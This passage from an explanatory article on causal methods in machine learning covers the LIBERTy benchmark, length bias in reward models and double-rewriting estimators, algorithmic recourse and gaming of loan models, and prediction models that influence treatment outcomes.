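| Experience | 0.866 | 0.285 | 0.168 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| Race | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| Certificates | 0.599 | 0.732 | 0.443 | 0.425 | 0.227 |
| Volunteering | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.066 | 0.335 | 0.251 |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.208 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.209 | 0.245 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 0.237 |

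Toker and colleagues expect a well-trained model to match the first column. This is reasonable for job applications because the setup resembles the conditions Li and colleagues set out. The text is supposed to mention all direct causes of quality, and quality does not affect the text. The predictions of a model that had learned the true probabilities would therefore respond to each change as quality does.

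The trained models had not learned them. T5 was the most accurate, at 70%, compared with 66% for DeBERTa and 49% for Qwen. But T5's predictions hardly changed with experience or volunteering, which both have large effects on quality. Education is correlated with both, so a model can predict fairly well from education alone. Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflects the causal structure best. This is true for the interviews, where its scores differ from the true effects by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. For the job applications, DeBERTa is closer (0.18 against 0.22).

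For the medical posts, Toker and colleagues leave out the comparison because the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease. They could equally have entered zero as the true effect of every symptom. DeBERTa's score for light sensitivity is 0.69, which is not a fault because the model has to infer the disease from its symptoms. A model that matched the true effects on y would ignore the symptoms and be useless for predicting the disease in this dataset.

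Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama respond little to gender, race and age, and attribute this to the training companies use to reduce bias in language models. This explanation is open to doubt. In the interviews, Llama's scores lie between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, so it responds about as little to the nurse's department and seniority as to demographic concepts. GPT-4o's score for race in the interviews is 0.72, the highest of the five models. This could reflect the nurse's department, which depends on race in the graph and for which GPT-4o's score is 1.20. A total effect combines a model's response to someone's race with its response to the job that the equations assigned along with it, so an auditor looking for discrimination would need to measure the two separately.

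### Wording that the generator adds

LIBERTy's texts were generated rather than written by people, which is an obvious objection to the benchmark. Thirteen annotators rated a sample of them, and the average ratings for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency were above 4.6 out of 5. The annotators found 98% of the intended concept values in the interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 85% in the job applications. If a statement never mentions the applicant's certificates, changing that concept may not affect the prediction, even if the classifier would respond to a mention of them.

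Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model, whatever kind of text the model receives, and that language models now write many real texts. The first point justifies scoring explanations on generated texts. But the best method on these texts may not be the best on human-written ones, and the reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is a reason to check whether it is.

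A more serious problem is that GPT-4o adds associations that are not in the graph. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the socioeconomic status of a 41-year-old woman in digital marketing, from low to medium. The second statement adds that she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams" and made brands more visible, although nothing in the graph connects status with leadership. If mentions of leadership raise a classifier's prediction, LIBERTy will record the increase as an effect of socioeconomic status. StarGAN could have caused the same kind of error by adding a tie whenever it turned a man's hair grey.

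Toker and colleagues can count this as a true effect under their definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. But a user who reads that the model responds to socioeconomic status is unlikely to think of leadership.

The table gives a rough idea of how much such routes may matter. In the graph, status affects quality only through volunteering, and its effect is 36% as large as that of volunteering (0.209 / 0.586). If Qwen responded to status only through volunteering, we would expect a score of about 0.36 × 0.335 = 0.12, but the actual score is 0.354. The difference may come from the mention of status itself, from associations that GPT-4o added or from unrelated changes in wording.

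Unrelated changes affect the scores because the scores add up absolute values, so random rises and falls do not cancel out. In one medical pair, the only intended change was that the patient no longer felt weak, but GPT-4o also rewrote the passages about work and birdwatching. Llama's scores in the interviews are nearly identical for every concept, as one would expect if it reacted mainly to rewording.

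A control like the one for StarGAN would help here too. GPT-4o could write each text again with the same concept values in a different order, and researchers could measure how much the predictions change. A concept's score would be meaningful only to the extent that it exceeded this change. Researchers who rewrite texts to test reward models face the same problem.

### Claims that the pairs can support

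*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they require, using Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Finding that certain internal activations predict refusal establishes an association. Changing the activations and seeing more refusals establishes an average effect under the conditions tested. Claiming that the change would have made the model refuse one particular request also requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed.

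In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods support. This figure depends on the interpretation of words such as "encodes", which some researchers use without a causal meaning.

The levels that Joshi and colleagues describe for interventions on activations also apply to texts. A plain difference in mean predictions is an association, the causal concept effect is the average effect of an intervention, and the individual effect is a counterfactual. LIBERTy can supply counterfactuals because Toker and colleagues recorded the noise, persona and template behind every text. No such record exists for real restaurant reviews, so CEBaB's edited versions can only approximate what the diner would have written.

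We can compute h(x′) − h(x) exactly for any two texts by running the model on both, but it is uncertain whether x′ is the right text to compare with x. LIBERTy defines the right x′ as the text that its equations and GPT-4o generate. This is enough to support a claim such as "changing gender in this process changes Qwen's predictions by this much".

Showing that bias training made GPT-4o less sensitive to gender would require comparing the model before and after that training. Predicting how Qwen would treat real applicants requires assuming that gender is related to education and to the wording of applications in the same way as in the generated data. Toker and colleagues invented the relation between gender and education, and GPT-4o supplied the one between gender and wording, so an employer would have to test Qwen on its own applications.

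## Reward models: does a longer answer cause a higher score

LIBERTy's texts come in pairs because a program wrote both versions. Most texts have only one version, so to learn how a model responds to a feature of a text, researchers have to rewrite the text with that feature changed. They do this to test reward models, which developers use to train chatbots.

A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Its input x is a question together with an answer, and its prediction ŷ is a score. The target y is the quality of the answer, or people's preference for it. Developers train the model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

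P(people prefer A to B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

As before, σ is the logistic function. If A scores 0.4 higher than B, the model predicts that about 60% of people would choose A. Developers train a language model to write answers with high scores, or use the scores to pick the best of several drafts. If length raises the score, the language model's answers will get longer, even if that doesn't help readers.

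### Why longer answers may score higher

People judge an answer after reading it, so the text causes their preference. The text in turn reflects how much effort went into it:

length ← effort → accuracy

length → x ← accuracy

y ← x → ŷ

Suppose that half of all answers come from careful writers and half from hasty ones. Careful writers give long answers 80% of the time and correct answers 90% of the time. For hasty writers, the figures are 20% and 50%. A reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and ignores length. Of the long answers, 82% are correct, compared with 58% of the short ones. Long answers therefore score 0.48 points more on average, even though padding an answer would not change its score.

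The difficulty of a question can also affect both the length and the quality of the answer. A hard question may need a longer answer and make mistakes more likely, which would hide an effect of length on the score rather than create the appearance of one.

A correlation between length and score is therefore hard to interpret. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the main influence on the scores. That may be right, but the same correlation could arise if length had no effect, or if it had a large effect that differences in quality partly offset.

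Comparing answers to the same question removes the influence of the question's difficulty. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers judged by language models, and also accounted for which model wrote each answer. On one dataset, an answer twice as long still ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But the same model can write a more thorough answer one time than another, and the more thorough answer tends to be both longer and better.

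The attribute that a judge is supposed to measure can also make an answer longer. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), longer answers from Google's Gemini models received higher scores for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. Length may have influenced the judges, or the longer answers may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. The paper could not distinguish between these explanations and recommends a study that holds length fixed.

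### Rewriting an answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) aim to estimate the causal concept effect of length on the score, using the definition given for the job applications. They instruct GPT-4o to make a short answer longer, or a long one shorter, and to change nothing else. They then measure how the score changes.

GPT-4o also corrects spelling, tidies the formatting and removes stray HTML tags, and a reward model may respond to all of these changes. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer is long and 2 points if it is tidy. Suppose also that the original answers are untidy and that GPT-4o tidies every answer it rewrites.

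| Version | Short original | Long original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 (short, untidy) | 4 (long, untidy) |
| Rewrite | 6 (long, tidy) | 5 (short, tidy) |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | 5 (short, tidy) | 6 (long, tidy) |
| Estimated effect of length, one rewrite | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Estimated effect of length, two rewrites | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

With one rewrite, the points for tidiness raise the estimated effect of length when the original is short and lower it when the original is long. These errors cancel in the average if half the originals are short, half are long, and all are equally untidy. If 80% of the originals are short, the estimate is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, more than twice the true effect of 1.

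The solution is to ask GPT-4o to reverse its own change and then compare the two rewritten versions. Both are tidy, so only length differs. Let r(x, 1) be a long rewrite of x and r(x, 0) a short one. The estimated effect for a single answer is

- h(r(x, 1)) − h(r(r(x, 1), 0)) if the original is short
- h(r(r(x, 0), 1)) − h(r(x, 0)) if the original is long

Averaging over all answers gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the answers that were originally short and those that were originally long, because lengthening a short answer may change the score more than shortening a long one.

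Their proof that the estimator is unbiased requires two assumptions. Let z be length, s the features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and u the features it may change, such as wording and punctuation. The first assumption is that the score is a sum:

h(x) = a(z, s) + b(u)

The second is that every rewrite draws u from the same distribution, whatever the original was like and whichever way its length is changed. The expected difference between a long rewrite and a short one is then

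a(1, s) + E[b(u)] − a(0, s) − E[b(u)] = a(1, s) − a(0, s)

which is the effect of length on that answer. The method doesn't require a list of the unintended changes.

Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from an online forum, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Four of the originals are short and four are long. These scores give the following estimates:

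| Method | Short originals | Long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | | | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Lengthening the short answers and then shortening them again raised their scores by 0.025 on average. Shortening the long answers and then lengthening them again lowered their scores by 0.009. The errors of a single rewrite therefore don't cancel here, even though the sample is balanced. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but the two methods also gave very different results on the full ELI5 data.

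### When rewriting fails

The second assumption fails if GPT-4o writes differently when it lengthens a text than when it shortens one. In one published example, it lengthens a question about the last time someone "compared" two things by asking about the last occasion on which they "drew a comparison". When it shortens the text, it returns to plain wording. If the reward model responds to stiff language, an estimate based on two rewrites will include that response in the effect of length.

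Rewriting can also remove information that a second rewrite can't restore. In an experiment on helpfulness, GPT-4o rewrote a summary of treatments for anxiety to be less helpful, then rewrote the result to be more helpful. The first rewrite was "There are pills and talking." In the second, GPT-4o asked the user for more details, because it had neither the original summary nor the user's question. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 with one rewrite and −0.007 with two. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the question could be a problem for attributes like helpfulness, but expect less trouble with length. But shortening can also remove facts, and GPT-4o may then restore the length with padding.

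Some attributes don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be more positive and then more negative, the final version was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites to find such cases and adjusted their instructions. For example, they told GPT-4o not to answer texts phrased as questions.

### Tests with known and unknown effects

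To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a model that ignores length. They used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive film reviews, and treated its output as the score. Because the model is very accurate, they assumed that length has almost no effect on its score.

They then selected reviews to create a series of datasets in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The plain difference in scores between long and short reviews grew with the correlation, although the model stayed the same. The estimate from two rewrites remained close to zero.

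A method that always returned zero would also pass this test. Another experiment used ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to estimate the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive. As helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, the plain difference increased. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and those from two rewrites varied less.

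For real reward models the true effect is unknown, but the estimates can change what one would conclude about a model. Reber and colleagues compared three:

| Reward model | Result |
|---|---|
| FsfairX | The plain comparison overstates the effect of length |
| OffsetBias, designed to correct biases in FsfairX | Length no longer raises the score, but complexity lowers it |
| ArmoRM | Little effect of length, and no penalty for complexity |

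Someone who relied on plain comparisons would have thought that FsfairX needed more correction than it did.

### Whether people prefer longer answers

None of these experiments involved asking people whether they like long answers, and one can compute the effect of length on the score without any information about y. Calling the effect a bias means claiming that length changes the score by more, or less, than it changes people's preference. That claim requires human judgments of the same pairs.

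The Bradley-Terry formula puts the two effects on the same scale. If the longer version scores 0.4 higher, the model predicts that 60% of readers will prefer it. If 60% actually do, the model has correctly learned that readers value length. It overrates length if only 45% do, and underrates it if 80% do.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected such judgments on pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They created the pairs by double rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general language models also judged the pairs.

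The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists about as often as the models did, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of those pairs, so list formatting is a less serious bias than it would seem from the scores alone. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. The average disagreement across the five features was 39.4%.

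Even a perfect reward model would show some of that disagreement. Suppose that for every pair, each reader has a 60% chance of preferring the longer version. A perfect model would score the longer version 0.4 higher every time, and so choose it in every pair. The majority of three readers would choose it in only about 65% of pairs, so the model would disagree with the majority on the other 35%. A model can also choose one kind of answer as often as people do but disagree with them on many individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs.

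People also differ in how long they want answers to be. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), at least 24% of participants asked a chatbot for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Length had less influence on the ratings of those who tended to ask for shorter answers. A reward model that gives everyone the same score for the same text can match these people's preferences only on average. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length, but acknowledges that people's true preferences may depend on length.

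The answer also depends on whether y stands for preference or quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were longer than rejected ones, but that preference was negatively associated with measures of safety. A reward model that favoured long clinical answers could therefore predict preferences well but safety poorly.

Length is hard to separate from content even in human judgments. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was the longer one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the best ones, and collected 300 more judgments from 12 people. They warn that even this doesn't isolate a preference for length, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis.

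Much of the disagreement about length bias arises because people have different changes in mind. An answer can get longer through padding, which adds words but no information and which few readers would want, or through an added explanation, which many readers would welcome. In RATE, the instruction to change only the length is close to an instruction to pad, so a positive effect on the score there is better evidence of a fault in the reward model than a correlation between length and score in ordinary answers.

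### Training reward models to ignore length

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with additional training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must choose the better of two answers, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 percentage points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

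Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The design makes this likely, because the feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new pairs. The reward model learns to penalise the feature instead of giving it the weight that people do.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by using ties. They assume that quality depends only on "causal attributes" such as accuracy and relevance. All other features, including length, are "spurious": they may correlate with quality but do not affect it. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

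1. A language model lists the attributes that determine quality for a question.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version becomes the preferred answer of a new pair.
3. Pairs of answers are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

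The ties train the reward model to score a long answer to the wrong question no higher than a short one. Nobody has to list the spurious features beforehand, because any difference between two irrelevant answers counts as spurious.

With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. Most of the improvement over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. In the version that scores each answer separately, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 sets of texts altered in ways such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant content. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% on altered texts, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

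Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 32 drafts. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice for 45% of the prompts and RRM's for 22%, with ties for the rest. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, so GPT-4 is a doubtful judge for a method meant to remove such biases.

Crome assumes that length doesn't matter to people. If some readers want longer answers, the method trains the reward model to ignore part of what it should predict. The theoretical analysis also assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. Length violates this assumption, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that such effects occur, which is partly why they chose ties with unrelated questions.

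*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part. On mathematical problems, the average score hardly varied between groups of answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the answers were observed rather than rewritten, so a reward model that favoured length could give the same result if the longer solutions contained more mistakes. Applying RATE to the model would test the effect of length more directly.

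Removing the effect of length can also make a reward model worse at its task. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two earlier methods, one that balances the lengths in the training data and one that separates length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the correlation between length and score but also lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

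## Loan applications: changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A lender's model can influence applicants much as a reward model influences a chatbot's answers. Algorithmic recourse is advice that tells rejected applicants what to change before applying again. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives the example of a bank that advises an applicant to raise their income by 10% and ask for a loan 3% smaller. An applicant who follows such advice changes their actual finances, not just the model's inputs. Whether this makes them more likely to repay depends on the causal graph.

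### A cheap change and an expensive one

Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income and half a low one. Half are reliable with money, independently of income. The lender records income but can't observe reliability. It also records whether an applicant uses a budgeting app, as 80% of reliable people and 20% of unreliable people do. The app itself has no effect on repayment:

income → y ← reliability → app

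income → ŷ ← app

On the lender's standard terms, the chances of repayment are:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 95% | 75% |
| Low income | 80% | 40% |

The model gives the exact probability of repayment for each combination of income and app use, and the lender approves anyone with at least 70%. Of the low-income applicants without the app, 20% are reliable, so the model predicts 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. They have two ways to get a loan:

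| Action | Predicted chance of repayment | True chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 48% |
| Install the app | 72% | 48% |
| Move to a high income | 79% | 79% |

If 500 of these applicants install the app, the lender expects 360 of them to repay, but only 240 do. The model's predictions were right for the people who already used the app, because most of them were reliable.

### Acceptance and improvement

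König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish two results of following advice. Acceptance means that the prediction becomes favourable (ŷ = 1), and improvement means that the true attribute does (y = 1). Acceptance without improvement is "gaming" the model. The study compares three kinds of advice:

- A counterfactual explanation gives the cheapest change to the inputs that makes ŷ = 1. It may include suppressor variables, as Haufe and colleagues point out.
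- Causal recourse, an earlier method, gives the cheapest action a for which P(ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) is high enough.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) gives the cheapest action a for which P(y = 1 | x, do(a)) is high enough.

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, causal recourse accounts for the effects of one input on another. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. For an applicant who has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, another 0.5 of income would be enough if spending stayed the same. If people spend a share α of any extra income, the applicant instead needs 0.5 / (1 − α) more. With α = 0.5 that is 1 unit, and with α = 1 no raise is enough.

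ICR is meant to find the way to improve y that takes the least effort, so it recommends only actions on causes of y. Any other action would add effort without changing y. In the loan example, ICR would recommend a higher income but never the app.

Improvement leads to acceptance only if the model recognises it. König and colleagues prove that changing causes of y leaves P(y | x) the same, provided that no unrecorded variable affects two of the others. An accurate model therefore stays accurate, and its average prediction after the action equals the probability of improvement, γ. Accepted applicants have predictions of at most 1 and rejected ones of at most the threshold t. If η is the share accepted, then

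γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and so η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted. This guarantee holds for averages over groups of similar people. To give a guarantee tailored to one person, the lender needs a different predictor that also uses the first application and the action.

### How often each kind of advice worked

König and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated settings, with ten runs of 200 people each. Two settings have three abstract inputs. In the first, all three cause y, and in the second, one is an effect of y. In the third setting, the task is to predict whether a programmer has senior-level skills from experience, education and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The fourth is based on a real Covid screening model and includes vaccinations and symptoms.

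The results below are for the versions of causal recourse and ICR that tailor advice to the individual, with a required probability of 95%. The refitted models were fitted to the original data, and costs are in arbitrary units.

| Setting | Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted after refit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs cause y | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
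| | ICR | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One input is an effect of y | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | ICR | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
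| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming setting, the first two methods recommended that everyone make their GitHub profile look better, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, at about 100 times the cost of the actions recommended by causal recourse.

Gaming doesn't explain every failure to improve, because fewer than half of the people who followed acceptance-focused advice improved even in the first setting, where gaming is impossible. The decision threshold was 0.5, and the action that takes the least effort raises the prediction only slightly above it, which leaves the chance of a good outcome at about 50%.

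Stopping near the threshold probably also explains why many of these people lost their acceptance after a refit, since refitting shifts the boundary slightly. Gaming can't be the reason in the first setting. In the Covid setting, nearly everyone was still accepted even though almost nobody improved.

The version of ICR that uses averages for groups of similar people was less dependable. In the Covid setting, it improved only 61% of people when the target was 75%, and 90% when the target was 95%. König and colleagues explain that the groups can include people whom the model would have accepted anyway.

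### Retraining on people who followed the advice

When a lender retrains its model, the training data will eventually include people who acted on its advice. Suppose 500 of 1,000 low-income applicants in the loan example use the app at first, and 360 of them would repay. Of the other 500, 240 would repay. If they install the app too, 600 of the 1,000 app users would repay. A model trained on these applicants predicts a 60% chance of repayment for each of them, so the lender rejects everyone, including the 500 it would have approved before. Advice to increase income doesn't have this effect, because the share of reliable people among the new high earners without the app is the same as among the old ones.

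*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, notes that recourse is meant to preserve P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. But installing the app lowers this probability from 72% to 60% for low-income app users.

König and colleagues give a similar example about Covid. A hospital wants to admit only visitors who are free of the virus, and half of its visitors are vaccinated. The virus is absent in 91% of vaccinated visitors and 9% of unvaccinated ones, and symptoms match infection in 95% of cases. The model admits everyone without symptoms. Causal recourse recommends suppressing symptoms, for example with cough drops, because this costs less than a vaccination. Doing so changes nobody's infection status, and the model's accuracy for people who follow the advice falls from about 95% to about 5%.

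A model refitted to a mix of old and new data rejects all unvaccinated people. The advice then works only for people who already had the vaccine, about 13% of those it was meant for. The rejected group includes unvaccinated visitors who never had symptoms, about 65% of whom are healthy.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of retraining in five types of simulated data and in a model of college admissions based on real data. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. With ICR, the rate didn't change in any setting. The size of this contrast partly reflects the design, which made effects of y easier to change than causes, so the two acceptance-focused methods always recommended changing an effect.

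Even advice about causes can be self-defeating, as another example in the 2025 paper shows. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.55, or above 0.45 if they have a degree. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub if and only if they are qualified, but everyone with a degree is active. An employer accepts applicants who are more likely than not to be qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree (55% are qualified) and rejects applicants without a degree who have no GitHub activity.

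Suppose all the rejected applicants get degrees. Their autonomy is below 0.55, and only the roughly 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. If the rejected applicants make up 20% of the new training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified drops to 43%, and the updated model rejects everyone with a degree. The individualised version of ICR would have correctly estimated an 18% chance of becoming qualified and not recommended a degree, but an estimate based on all degree holders would have been 55%.

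A lender may also retrain its model many times. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the lender's model and the advice together to discourage tricks such as opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. For linear models, they prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses to the advice are weak enough. In their experiments on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate inputs that don't affect repayment.

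Applicants who really improve can still be rejected if they compete for loans. A bank with a fixed number of loans has to raise its threshold when many applicants improve their scores. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the advice applicants were given, even if the scoring model stays the same.

### What one has to know to give the advice

The individualised version of ICR requires a full structural causal model that includes y. It holds the unobserved influences on a person fixed, as with the counterfactual job applications, but here the method has to infer them from the application. Nobody knows the applicant's current y, so the method considers both possible values and weights them by the model's prediction.

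The group version requires only the causal graph. It estimates the effect of an action among people who match the applicant on everything the action doesn't affect. If the action is getting vaccinated, the group could be people with the same postcode. It can't be defined by symptoms, because vaccination affects them.

The group version also assumes that no two variables share an unrecorded cause. The loan example violates this assumption because reliability affects both the app and repayment. The advice about income is still right, since income and reliability are independent. If instead 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners were reliable, the model would predict an 85% chance of repayment for high earners without the app, partly because people who already earn a lot are more often reliable. A low earner without the app who got a raise would have a 76% chance of repaying.

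König and colleagues acknowledge that causal models and graphs are rarely available, and their experiments assumed correct ones. Plečko and colleagues add that circumstances can change between two applications. A student who retakes an exam after two weeks has much the same ability as before, but perhaps not the same amount of sleep or stress. An individualised calculation that keeps all unobserved influences fixed would not account for such changes. Data on the same people before and after they act would help to estimate how much these influences stay the same.

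### The applicant's case for advice aimed at acceptance

An applicant may reasonably prefer the advice that's easier to follow. A budgeting app takes minutes to install, while a higher income may be out of reach, and someone who needs a loan this month can't wait for a degree to raise their earnings.

Some rejected applicants also don't need to improve their chance of repaying. In the loan example, 20% of low-income applicants without the app are reliable, and their true chance of repayment is 80%, well above the lender's threshold. For them, installing the app corrects the lender's mistake, and advice to earn more would be unnecessary.

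König and colleagues concede that gaming can be justified if a model performs a morally questionable task. They also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Someone who can't enter an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid needs to know that the decision was based on their country, even though it has no effect on infection. For such cases, they suggest also showing explanations that reflect how the model works.

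Their main argument against acceptance-focused advice is that a lender can't honour it for long. If the lender guarantees acceptance, it commits to wrong decisions, and if it doesn't, applicants may spend effort on a change that doesn't affect the next model's prediction. The other 80% of applicants in the example also take a risk, since they have only a 40% chance of repaying the loan and a default may leave them worse off than a rejection. A lender that can't tell the two groups apart would do better to look for a more direct measure of reliability than to recommend the app to everyone.

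### When the prediction affects the outcome

So far the lender's decision has had no effect on whether an applicant would repay. Suppose that instead of rejecting applicants below 70%, the lender charges them a higher interest rate, and that the larger instalments reduce the chance of repayment from 48% to 42%. An applicant who installs the app gets the standard rate and keeps the 48%. The app now affects repayment, but only through the lender's response to the prediction:

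app → ŷ → interest rate → y

The earlier result that setting a mere symptom leaves y unchanged therefore holds only if nobody who can influence y acts on the prediction. Doctors routinely act on predictions, and the records used to train a medical model already reflect their past decisions.

In a well-known example, Rich Caruana and others described in 2015 a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that the data covered 14,199 patients and that the model learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that patients with asthma had a lower recorded risk because hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care.

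Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die with ordinary care. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but only 5% die with intensive care, which they all receive. The graph is

asthma → intensive care → death, and asthma → death

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and a 10% risk for the others. If a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to admit, it would send the patients with asthma home, and their risk would rise to 20%.

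Nothing in the graph affects both asthma and death, so there is no confounding by a common cause, unlike in the earlier hospital example. If an experimenter gave people asthma at random and doctors kept their usual practice, 5% of people with asthma would still die, compared with 10% of people without it. Asthma lowers the risk of death under that practice because its effect through treatment (a reduction of 15 percentage points) is larger than its direct effect (an increase of 10), so the prediction fails when the practice changes.

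Confounding does affect estimates of the benefit of intensive care from the same records. Asthma influences both whether patients receive intensive care and whether they die, so comparing patients who received intensive care with those who didn't gives a benefit of 5 points instead of the true 15. Adding treatment to the model's inputs wouldn't correct the estimate, because the records contain no patients with asthma who received ordinary care.

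### Prediction models in treatment decisions

A model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

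To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the two kinds of tumour are equally common, that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones, and that six-month survival is as follows:

| Policy | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

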